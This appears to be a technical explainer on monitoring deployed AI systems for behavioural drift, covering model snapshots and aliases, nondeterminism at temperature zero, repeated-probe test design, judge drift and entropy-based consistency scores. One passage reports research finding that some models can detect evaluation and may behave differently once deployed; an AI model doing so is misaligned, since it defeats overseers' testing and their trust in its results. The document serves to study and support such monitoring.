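# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI systems with repeated tests and response entropy

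## What behavioural drift is and how a deployed system comes to change

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how likely a deployed AI system is to give each kind of answer to the same input. If an assistant refused a certain request one time in ten in March and refuses it half the time in June, it has drifted, even if the product and model names stayed the same. This matters to anyone who relies on the earlier behaviour, such as a developer whose program reads the answers automatically, or a hospital that approved the system based on its test results. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece.

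### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed system, as users interact with it, consists of a model and its serving software, settings, system prompt, retrieval sources and tools. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

The model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes them, and a successor model has an entirely new set. Quantisation is a smaller change, in which the provider stores each weight at lower precision, say 8 bits instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The rounding slightly shifts the model's output probabilities. This makes no visible difference where one answer was much more probable than the rest, but where the top two were nearly tied, it may reverse their order.

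Serving software receives requests, runs the model on the provider's chips and returns the text, often after a safety classifier (a smaller model that flags or blocks certain content) has checked it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company reworked this layer on 3 February 2026 to make GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster, without changing the weights. A speed-up need not change any answers, but new software or chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes, which can again change the outcome of a near-tie. Faults also occur in the code that prepares the input. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the model can process.

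Settings also affect behaviour, including those a developer never sets. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate working a model produces before it answers. GPT-5 used a medium level by default, GPT-5.1 used none, and GPT-5.5 went back to medium, so a developer who left the setting blank and moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 changed both the model and its reasoning effort. A setting can also fail to take effect. Until a fix on 9 January 2026, two of OpenAI's image models edited pictures at high fidelity even when callers had asked for low.

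The remaining parts mostly belong to the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every user's message. A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents from which the system fetches passages for the model to read, so an operator can change the answers about returns just by loading a new returns policy. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search, and they can change quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 30 October 2026 the company began to let developers replace the whole tool list during a running session of its Agents API, a service for building systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Users' inputs are not part of the system, but they also change with the season, the news and the kind of people who use the product.

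### Sampling, temperature and the response distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual conversion is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1. At T = 1 the better one has a probability of 73%. At T = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. As T approaches zero the software picks the top token nearly every time. A related setting, top_p, restricts the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Because each token depends on those before it, one different draw early on can send the whole answer another way, from a refusal to a full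 reply.

A system can give different answers to the same question, so its behaviour is a response distribution, written p_t(a|x), which gives the probability that the system gives answer a to input x at time t. Each a is a category of answer, such as "refuses" or "complies", because two long answers rarely match word for word. A tester outside the company usually cannot read this probability directly and has to estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers in each category. Some providers block other methods. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature or top_p for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, and does not return the model's token probabilities.

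Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, uses a fuller version of the same object. There, the distribution of a response can depend on the prompt and the whole recorded history of the interaction. The distribution is also indexed by time, because it may reflect the model, the rule for choosing tokens, the retrieval system and the circumstances of deployment. The practical question then becomes "Has the system's behavior changed?" rather than how good one answer is.

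In p_t(a|x), x is only what the tester or user sends. The system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tools are part of p_t, although the model receives the system prompt as input. An edit to the system prompt therefore counts as drift of the deployed system, even though the model is the same as before.

### Four things that look alike

An operator who notices more refusals this month than last may be looking at any of four things.

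| What happened | Response distribution for a given input | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | unchanged | the same |
| Behavioural drift | changed | the same |
| Input shift | unchanged | a different mix |
| Change within a conversation | unchanged | the input itself has grown |

Chance alone produces larger swings in test results than most people expect. If a system refuses a certain question with probability 0.3 and is asked it ten times, the expected count is three refusals, but about 30% of such sets of ten will contain at most one refusal or at least five. Someone who saw one refusal on Monday and five on Friday could easily conclude, wrongly, that the provider had changed something.

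Input shift works through the average. If q_t(x) is the share of requests at time t that are of kind x, the overall rate of answer a is

P_t(a) = Σ_x q_t(x) p_t(a|x)

and it moves when either factor moves. Imagine a system that refuses 2% of ordinary questions and 60% of questions about drug doses. With dose questions at 5% of traffic, it refuses 4.9% of all requests. Let their share rise to 15% and the figure becomes 10.7%, more than double, while the system treats every individual question exactly as before. The reverse can happen too: if refusals of dose questions fell to about 21% in the same month, the total would stay at 4.9% and a large change in behaviour would leave no trace in it. Statistics from live traffic mix the two factors together. Putting the same questions again holds x still, so that only p_t can move.

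"Drift" has a narrower meaning here than in some of the literature. Machine-learning researchers have long studied concept drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in the relation between the data and the correct labels. Xie extends the word to language models and counts any change in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy as drift. This broad definition suits an operator who wants an alarm for anything unusual. To find out whether the system itself changed, it is better to treat changes in the prompts separately from the rest.

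A long conversation is the hardest case for a user to recognise, because the input x includes everything said so far. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed and varied only the preceding conversation. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the conversation and asked unrelated questions in the copy, such as one about a favourite programming language, so that the questions did not affect the original session. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept an assistant's usual reserve ("I don't have preferences"). For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

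On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. The effect was often present at the first measurement and did not build steadily. Compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably remove it. The sizes warrant some caution because the main analysis rests on five coding-related questions, normally with one answer to each at each point, and the full set of 25 questions gave smaller shifts for 22 of the 23 models. Still, the effect is enough to explain how an assistant can seem different in the afternoon than in the morning when the provider has changed nothing, and it is a good reason to put every test question in a fresh conversation.

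### Model names, snapshots and aliases

Developers choose a model by naming it in each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, a model version that the provider says is fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version. On 13 January 2026 OpenAI switched the alias gpt-realtime-mini from an October snapshot to one dated 15 December 2025. Programs that used the alias got a different model that day with no change to their code, while programs that named the October snapshot kept the old one.

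Providers differ in how often they change the model behind an alias. OpenAI's chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, its consumer product, and OpenAI announced a release or update under that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI also changed its description of chat-latest from the latest "Instant" model to the latest model available to paying subscribers. It calls chat-latest a snapshot, but in the terms used here it is an alias. Google changes the version behind its "latest" names at every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email.

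A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic used to put a date in the names of its Claude snapshots and also offered shorter aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent dated version. Since the 4.6 generation, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the names have no date but still refer to snapshots. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 therefore refers to a fixed snapshot, even though it has the same form as the alias claude-sonnet-4-5.

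A snapshot does not guarantee fixed behaviour either. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration behind a name constant, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. The company says these updates occasionally produce "minor" differences in behaviour, and it tells developers who notice a difference under a stable name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Faults in this layer have at times been more serious, as Anthropic's service faults of 2025 showed. Google makes a looser promise than Anthropic, saying that its stable models "usually don't change".

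Companies also retire snapshots. Anthropic gives each model name its own retirement schedule, and Google may withdraw a preview model with two weeks' notice. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced on 8 May 2026 that it would remove two chat models on 10 August. Once a snapshot is removed, nobody outside the company can query it, so any comparison has to rely on answers saved while it was still running.

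### Drift and deterioration

Behavioural drift can be an improvement or a decline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had weakened both models' understanding of pictures. The two models then did better on visual tasks, although their names stayed the same. A repeated test that included pictures should have detected this improvement as drift, and OpenAI recommended that developers whose work involved images rerun their evaluations.

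Even an improvement can cause problems if an operator has added instructions to work around the old weakness or set an alarm threshold by the old error rate. Whether a change is an improvement often depends on how the system is used. Fewer refusals of questions about drug doses would please a hospital pharmacist but worry the operator of a homework helper. A difference in p_t(a|x) establishes that behaviour changed, but judging the change better or worse requires a standard, such as a correct answer or a written policy. Much of the argument over the 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions came from treating whether behaviour had changed and whether it had got worse as the same question.

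### Why a test before release is not enough

A test before release estimates p_t(a|x) at one time, for the inputs the testers thought of and the configuration they tested. Every change described above can happen after that test. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that researchers have found some models able to detect when they are being evaluated. Such models may behave differently once deployed. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue on conceptual rather than experimental grounds that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, are limited because a good score on isolated questions does not show whether a system stays reliable over a long period of use. They propose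 questions that adapt and vary, but this makes drift harder to detect, because if the questions change between two dates, a difference in the answers may come from the questions rather than the system.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

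The methods for monitoring deployed systems are less settled than the duty to monitor them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Its report, NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026), describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". The known barriers it lists include detecting drift and a shortage of reliable reference answers for checking a system in service. Participants also saw a need for agreed baselines, with thresholds beyond which a deviation should trigger a review. One participant complained that people in the field ignore the uncertainty in their own monitoring results.

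The report records what practitioners and researchers said and does not test any method. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so it does not cover later work on drift detection. The workshops did not settle how often to repeat a test. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and participants also asked whether the schedule should follow the calendar or particular events.

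## Building a test that can be repeated

A repeated test estimates the response distribution on several dates and compares the estimates. The questions, the way of asking them and the way of sorting the answers have to stay the same throughout, so correcting an early mistake in any of them usually means starting the series again.

### Behaviours and probes

The tester first chooses behaviours that would matter if they changed, and defines a few answer categories for each. For example, a pharmacy might want to know whether its assistant states a dose, declines, or refers the customer to a pharmacist. The categories should not overlap, and one should cover empty or unreadable answers so that every answer can be classified.

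A probe is a fixed test question, asked again at every assessment. A small change in the system affects answers most on probes near the boundary of a behaviour. In the two-token example above, at T = 1, raising one token's score by 0.2 increases its probability from 50% to 55% if it starts at 50%, but only to 99.2% if it starts at 99%. Answers to borderline probes also vary more by chance, so a good set also includes clear-cut probes, where any change would be surprising.

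The test includes paraphrases because a single wording can be unrepresentative. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to open-weight models in 250 random question orders and with 100 rewordings of each question, mostly at temperature zero. Changing the order alone shifted the scores. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording increased the variation further.

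A tester should therefore write the paraphrases once and reuse them unchanged at every assessment. Asking each question in a new session removes the effect of question order, but Tosato and colleagues mostly asked their questions one after another in the same conversation.

### Settings, sessions and stored answers

Each request needs a log entry with the time, the requested model name, any version identifier returned, the system prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the maximum length, and the versions of the tools and retrieval index. The log should also show which settings the tester left at their defaults.

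Gaps in such a log are hard to fill afterwards. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reanalysed five studies that had repeatedly asked language models to recommend brands. The saved files for one set of 150 answers don't include the temperature setting. An earlier version of the paper gave it as 0.3 and the original manuscript as 0.7, and the records don't show which is right. The files also name only the model family, so nobody can tell which version gave the answers.

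A repeat is one of several independent answers to the same probe on the same occasion. Each repeat needs a fresh session without stored memory. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this by sending each of 14,130 planned questionnaire items as a separate request. But their retry rule would not suit a drift test. When a model refused or gave an unusable answer, they asked again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid answer. If a system's refusal rate rose from 10% to 50%, the chance of five refusals in a row would rise only from 0.001% to about 3%, so the results would barely show the change. A drift test should retry only requests that failed in transmission and count a refusal as an answer.

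Testers can sort the answers using a simple rule, people or a judge, which is a model or classifier that sorts or grades answers. Simple rules also make mistakes. In one of the brand studies, the software looked for the accounting firm EY by matching the letters "ey" anywhere in the text and found it in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. A corrected rule that matched "ey" only as a whole word found it in 437. Keeping the full text of the answers, rather than only the counts, lets a tester sort them again after finding such an error.

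### Baseline variation

Before looking for change, the tester has to know how much the answers differ when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured this for gpt-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, and llama3.1-8b, an open-weight model run locally. There were five types of prompt: loosely specified summaries, loosely specified advice, light constraints such as a three-line haiku, requests for a style, and strict constraints. The main set had 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and a smaller set had 25 prompts with 20 runs each, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

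In the table, the unique fraction is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model and way of asking | Unique fraction, T = 0 | Overlap, T = 0 | Unique fraction, T = 0.7 | Overlap, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, same prompt | 0.240 | 0.893 | 0.987 | 0.518 |
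| gpt-4o-mini, reworded prompt | 0.572 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.440 |
| gpt-4o-mini, previous answer fed back | 0.200 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| llama3.1-8b, same prompt | 0.093 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.471 |
| llama3.1-8b, reworded prompt | 0.274 | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.403 |
| llama3.1-8b, previous answer fed back | 0.100 | 0.910 | 0.973 | 0.632 |

The unique fraction cannot reach zero, since 30 identical answers still score 1/30, or 0.033. At 30 runs, 0.240 means about seven distinct texts and 0.093 about three. Very different response distributions can give the same fraction. Seven distinct texts could be 24 copies of one answer and six answers that occur once each, or a nearly even split. So 0.240 does not support Nicholson's reading that the output differs about a quarter of the time.

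Both measures also compare wording rather than meaning. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, so a test that flagged any new wording would raise alarms constantly. Nicholson left out refusals, so the study gives no baseline for refusal rates.

Sorting answers into categories removes harmless differences in wording, but a model can still give different answers to the same question. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times. Models with 2 to 10 billion parameters typically answered between 50% and 85% of the questions consistently, and models with 50 to 80 billion appeared much more consistent.

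Questionnaire studies provide a test-retest check of whether the same instrument gives the same result twice. Shao and colleagues gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine commercial models, five times each in Chinese and in English. Most models gave similar answers each time, and the five runs of one model differed much less than the runs of different models. Given the other runs, a classifier could identify the model behind a new run from its item answers about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. This is good evidence that fixed questions in fresh sessions give reproducible results, but all the main runs took place between 10 and 17 April 2026, so they provide little evidence about stability over months.

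Shao and colleagues also tried a second version of the instructions between 25 and 28 June, and some answers changed. Because both the wording and the date were different, drift in the deployed models may account for part of the difference, as they acknowledge. Running the old version again in June would have separated the effect of the wording from that of drift.

The tester should build the baseline for a new test from several complete assessments, run on different days and at different hours, before drawing any conclusion about change. Comparing two of these assessments is a null test, which should show no difference beyond chance.

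### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Nicholson's results show that a single answer per probe isn't enough, even at temperature zero. The reason is again that rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and so does the next sum. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

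Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order mainly to variation in the size of the batch, the group of requests from many users that a server processes together. Batch size affects how the software divides up the long sums. With many requests, each processor core can take a whole sum, while with few the software may split one sum across several cores and combine the partial totals. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that a chip runs many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. The paper rejects this as the main cause because the calculation of the token scores normally gives identical results whenever the server processes exactly the same set of requests.

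The company quotes the explanation it disputes from a recent preprint, and the same sentence appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Yuan and colleagues disagree with the company about thread timing but agree that batch size matters. They ran four open-weight models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, using every combination of two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The standard deviation was zero with 32-bit numbers. That model writes long reasoning before it answers, which creates many opportunities for a near-tie. The accuracy of the two models without such reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same competition.

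In one example, the answers from two runs diverged at a near-tie between two words. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

Outputs can vary even without batching. The output of Nicholson's local model varied although it processed one request at a time. Nicholson did not identify the cause, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines one possibility, prefix caching, in which the server reuses earlier work on the opening of a prompt. This changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic even when each request runs alone.

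Software can prevent the batching effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted this method. People who run their own servers can install it, but API customers cannot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, across thousands of answers from OpenAI's API with the random seed fixed, a small number of token positions still diverged.

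A tester behind an API needs to repeat each prompt at any temperature. Spreading the repeats over several hours helps, because twenty requests sent in one minute may all run under the same server load. The baseline would then show too little variation for comparison with a busier day.

### Dividing the budget between probes and repeats

Suppose a tester can afford a fixed number of requests per assessment and wants to estimate an average, such as the refusal rate over all questions of a certain kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on each question into the question's own mean and random noise around it. With Q probes and n repeats of each, the variance of the average score is then about

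σ²_probe/Q + σ²_repeat/(Qn)

where σ²_probe measures how much the probes' true rates differ from one another and σ²_repeat how much repeated answers to one probe vary. The number of repeats appears only in the second term. As n grows, that term approaches zero and the first stays where it was, so further repeats no longer help. More probes shrink both.

In published measurements, differences between tasks often account for most of the variance. *L2-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, attributes 85% to 92% of the total variance to them. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with two prompts. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. These last two figures come from one benchmark at one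 temperature.

The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) in percentage points for an example system that refuses 30% of borderline questions on average, with σ²_probe = 0.12 and σ²_repeat = 0.09.

| Probes × repeats | Refusal rate on one date | Change between dates, new probes each time | Change between dates, same probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
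| 50 × 20 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 × 5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The first two rows show that repeating the same probes has a limited effect on error. Sending twenty times as many requests reduces the error on a single date only from 6.5 to 5.0 points, and no number of repeats could bring it below 4.9. Using the same 1,000 requests for 1,000 different probes reduces it to 1.4.

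Reusing the probes matters even more for drift. If a probe about sleeping pills draws many refusals in March, it will probably draw many in June as well, and subtracting one rate from the other removes what is peculiar to that probe. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, because they gain precision without extra data. The variance of the estimated change becomes about

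σ²_change/Q + 2σ²_repeat/(Qn)

where σ²_change measures how unevenly the change affects the probes. It is zero if nothing changed or every probe moved by the same amount, as the last column assumes. With 50 probes and 20 repeats, a rise of 5 points in the refusal rate is then 3.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With new probes on the second date it would be 0.7, and nobody could tell it from chance.

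Real changes are often uneven. If one probe in five rose by 25 points and the rest did not change, the average would again rise by 5 points, but σ²_change would be 0.01. The standard error would then be 1.9 points with 50 probes and 20 repeats, and 1.5 with 200 probes and 5 repeats. Using more probes therefore still helps in a paired test if the tester wants to draw conclusions beyond the probes tested.

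The tester computes the change for each probe, takes the standard deviation of those changes and divides it by √Q. Treating all the answers as one pool of independent trials gives the wrong margin. Zhou and colleagues found that, on their programming problems, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about the fixed set. Paraphrases need similar care because the answers to five versions of one question tend to change together. Miller found that standard errors that allow for such groups can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. The easiest solution is to average the results for all paraphrases of a question and count them as one probe.

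### How many repeats a single probe needs

Averaging one answer from each of 1,000 probes cannot show which probe's answers changed. Estimating Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a response distribution is, also requires several answers per probe. Each probe must therefore be repeated enough times to reveal a change in its own answers.

Żatuchin simulated how the number of answers affects a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference. The simulation compared counts of recommended brands in two equal-sized sets of answers, with one model and one prompt. For a large difference, the power was only 0.15 to 0.19 with five answers in each set, and reaching 0.8 took 15 to 25 answers. A large difference here is a Cliff's delta of 0.474. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random answer from one set names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the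 chance of the reverse. A medium difference (0.33) needed 30 answers or more. With three answers in each set, the rank test in the simulation could never reach the usual 5% significance level.

These figures come from simulated brand counts, so they are only a rough guide for other behaviours. They replace the fixed numbers of runs recommended in the first version of the paper, which were based on what it described as 450 observations. Those values turned out to match the output of a synthetic data generator, which a later cell of the analysis notebook had substituted for the study files. Another result came from a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer. Version 2 withdraws the fixed recommendations and recomputes the affected results. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product, and all five reanalysed studies came from the same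 research group.

The revised paper instead recommends a pilot to estimate the variance within a question and the variance between the questions the tester wants to tell apart. The number of runs is then four times the first variance divided by the second. One or two runs were enough for 250 different questions, but the estimate for five versions of one gift question was 56 runs, and the data could not rule out any higher number. This rule is for telling questions apart, whereas a drift test compares a probe's results with its own earlier results. The power figures are the better guide for a drift test because differences between probes do not reduce the number of repeats it needs.

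### When the judge changes

If a language model classifies the answers, it can drift too. Suppose this judge counts 30 refusals in 100 answers in March and 40 in June. The deployed system may have become more cautious, or the judge may have started counting polite warnings as refusals.

In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring system from the retailer Target. It samples product recommendations every four hours, and OpenAI's o3 language model scores each for relevance from 1 to 10. Scores of 3 or less raise an alert. They warn that the model behind the company's endpoint could change without notice, and their tests of two judge prompts suggest how much that might matter. The prompts described the task identically but differed in response format and scoring instructions. On nearly the same set of about 420 product pairs, one prompt led to alerts for 24.1%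 of pairs and the other for 20.3%.

The new prompt affected other judges more. Their quality was measured by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen bad recommendation below a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUC fell from 0.871 to 0.829 for o3, from 0.856 to 0.668 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.836 to 0.528 for GPT-5. A judge's instructions therefore need the same version control as the probes.

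The tester should use a pinned snapshot as the judge, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider can replace it. Even then, the judge's scores may vary a little. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that language-model judges are also subject to the batching effect.

In the example, the tester can check whether the judge changed by running June's judge over the stored answers from March. If it now labels 39 of them as refusals instead of 30, most of the apparent rise came from the judge. If it still labels 30, the system's answers are the more likely cause. When a comparison matters, it is safer still to score both sets together, in mixed order and without their dates.

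Rescoring shows that a judge has changed, but finding out which version was right requires a check set of answers that people have labelled. For MOSS, two reviewers independently labelled 498 product pairs without seeing any model's scores, and a third settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 85% of the pairs, and o3 agreed with each of them about equally often. It is therefore unrealistic to expect a judge to match every label, and a drop below its usual agreement rate on the same set is a better warning sign.

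### Repeating on a schedule

The interval between tests limits how precisely a tester can date a change. A monthly test can miss a fault that lasts two weeks, and it can date a permanent change only to within a month. Testing on a fixed schedule, at similar times of day, keeps comparisons simple. Extra tests are worthwhile when the provider announces an update, and both before and after the operator edits the system prompt.

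MOSS runs often enough to compare each run with its own recent history. After every run, it records the time, the judge's identity, the mean and median scores, the share of alerts and the number of pairs. It issues a warning if, compared with the previous seven days (about 42 runs), the mean score has fallen by 1.5 points or the share of alerts has risen by 15 percentage points. To catch slow decline, it also compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns at a gap of 1 point in the mean score or 10 percentage points in the share of alerts. A sudden 2-point rise in the mean score also raises an alert, because in a stable system such a rise is more often caused by a data fault than by a real improvement.

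This history alone cannot distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the recommendations, and Nesen and colleagues intend it to be used alongside regular rescoring of a fixed set. They chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly the checks detect a change or how often they raise a false alarm. The thresholds therefore do not establish a minimum detectable change, the smallest change a test would find with a stated probability.

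## Shannon entropy as a measure of consistency

After sorting the repeats of a probe into answer categories, the tester has a set of counts, such as 14 refusals, 4 full answers and 2 hedged ones. Shannon entropy turns these counts into one number for how spread out the answers are. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to measure the information in messages. For a response distribution with K categories and probabilities p_1 to p_K, it is

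H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where a category with probability zero adds nothing. The quantity −log p_k is large for rare answers and zero for certain ones, so entropy is the average surprise on seeing an answer.

The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. Entropy is zero when every answer falls in one category. It reaches its maximum, log K, when all K categories are equally likely. This maximum is 1 bit for two categories, 1.585 bits for three and 2 bits for four.

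In practice the tester uses the observed shares in place of the true probabilities, which introduces an error when there are few answers. For the counts 14, 4 and 2, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms are

0.3602 + 0.4644 + 0.3322 = 1.1568

or about 1.157 bits. If the other six answers had all been full answers, the split would be 14/6 and the entropy 0.881 bits. Refusals make up 70% in both cases, but the first system has two alternatives to refusing and the second has one. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely categories that would be just as spread out, here 2.23 and 1.84.

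### Normalised entropy

Dividing H by log K gives a score from 0 to 1, which helps when probes have different numbers of categories. K has to be the number of categories the tester defined beforehand, including any that stayed empty. With three defined categories, responses split 14/4/2 score 0.730 and responses split 14/6/0 score 0.556. A tester who counted only the categories that occurred would divide the entropy of the 14/6/0 split by log 2 and get 0.881, making the more consistent system appear less consistent.

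The number of answers also limits the entropy. Five answers can fall into at most five categories, so their entropy cannot exceed log 5 (2.322 bits or 1.609 nats), even if the tester defined twenty categories.

### Other consistency scores

The simplest alternative to entropy is the share of answers that fall in the most common category. Another is Σp_k², the probability that two independent answers fall in the same category. The table compares both with entropy for sets of twenty answers.

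| Split of 20 answers | Entropy in bits | Share of commonest answer | Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 19/1 | 0.286 | 95% | 0.905 |
| 14/6 | 0.881 | 70% | 0.580 |
| 12/8 | 0.971 | 60% | 0.520 |
| 14/4/2 | 1.157 | 70% | 0.540 |
| 14/2/2/2 | 1.357 | 70% | 0.520 |

The scores can rank the same systems differently. Twenty answers split 14/2/2/2 are more consistent than twenty split 12/8 by the share of the most common answer, less consistent by entropy, and equally consistent by Σp². The rankings differ because the scores weight rare answers differently. A category with two of the twenty answers adds only 0.01 to Σp² but 0.33 bits to the entropy. The share of the most common answer ignores how the rest are divided.

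Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, report both entropy and the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They describe the two as monotonically related, meaning that one always falls as the other rises. This is not quite right, even with their five runs per question, because splits of 3/2 and 3/1/1 both have a share of 60% but have entropies of 0.673 and 0.950 nats.

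In an appendix to *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) criticise entropy for falling slowly as answers converge. If one answer in nine disagrees with the rest, the entropy is still about half a bit. This sensitivity to rare answers can be an advantage in drift testing, because entropy rises from 0 to 0.286 bits when a system starts to refuse one request in twenty. But one misclassified answer in twenty produces the same increase, so a tester should read the answers that differ before concluding anything from a small rise.

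Σp² has an advantage in small samples because the share of answer pairs that match estimates it without systematic error. In the 14/4/2 split, 98 of the 190 pairs match, or 51.6%.

All three scores are closely related through a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi,

H_α = log(Σ_k p_k^α) / (1 − α)

in which a higher order α gives less weight to rare answers. As α approaches 1 the formula becomes Shannon entropy. At α = 2 it is −log Σp², and as α grows without limit it approaches −log of the commonest answer's share. Reporting the counts themselves lets readers calculate whichever score they prefer.

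### How the categories decide the result

The same answers can have high or low entropy depending on how the tester groups them. Suppose a shop asks its assistant eight times how long customers have to return a pair of shoes. The tester could compare the exact text, have a program extract the first number written in digits, ask a judge whether each answer gives a return period or refers the customer to the store, or group answers that mean the same thing.

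| Answer | Times | Extracted number | Judge's label | Group by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days. | 2 | 30 | gives a period | A |
| We accept returns for 30 days. | 1 | 30 | gives a period | A |
| You have 30 days from delivery. | 1 | 30 | gives a period | B |
| You have 14 days. | 1 | 14 | gives a period | C |
| You have two weeks. | 1 | none | gives a period | C |
| Please contact the store. | 1 | none | refers to store | D |
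| Please ask the store. | 1 | none | refers to store | D |

The entropies are:

| Way of sorting | Split | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 2/1/1/1/1/1/1 | 2.75 |
| Group by meaning | 3/2/2/1 | 1.91 |
| Extracted number | 4/3/1 | 1.41 |
| Judge's label | 6/2 | 0.81 |

Entropy calculated from the exact text of eight answers is close to its maximum of 3 bits, mostly because of differences in wording that no customer would care about. At ordinary temperatures, almost every one of Nicholson's runs produced a new text, so this entropy would already be near its maximum and could hardly rise if the system became less consistent.

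Extraction ignores differences in wording but depends on the program's rules. Here the rules did not cover "two weeks", so that answer was grouped with the two that give no time period. The judge gives 30 days and 14 days the same label. That would suit a test of whether the assistant answers or passes the customer on, but the shop would need finer categories to check whether customers are told the right deadline.

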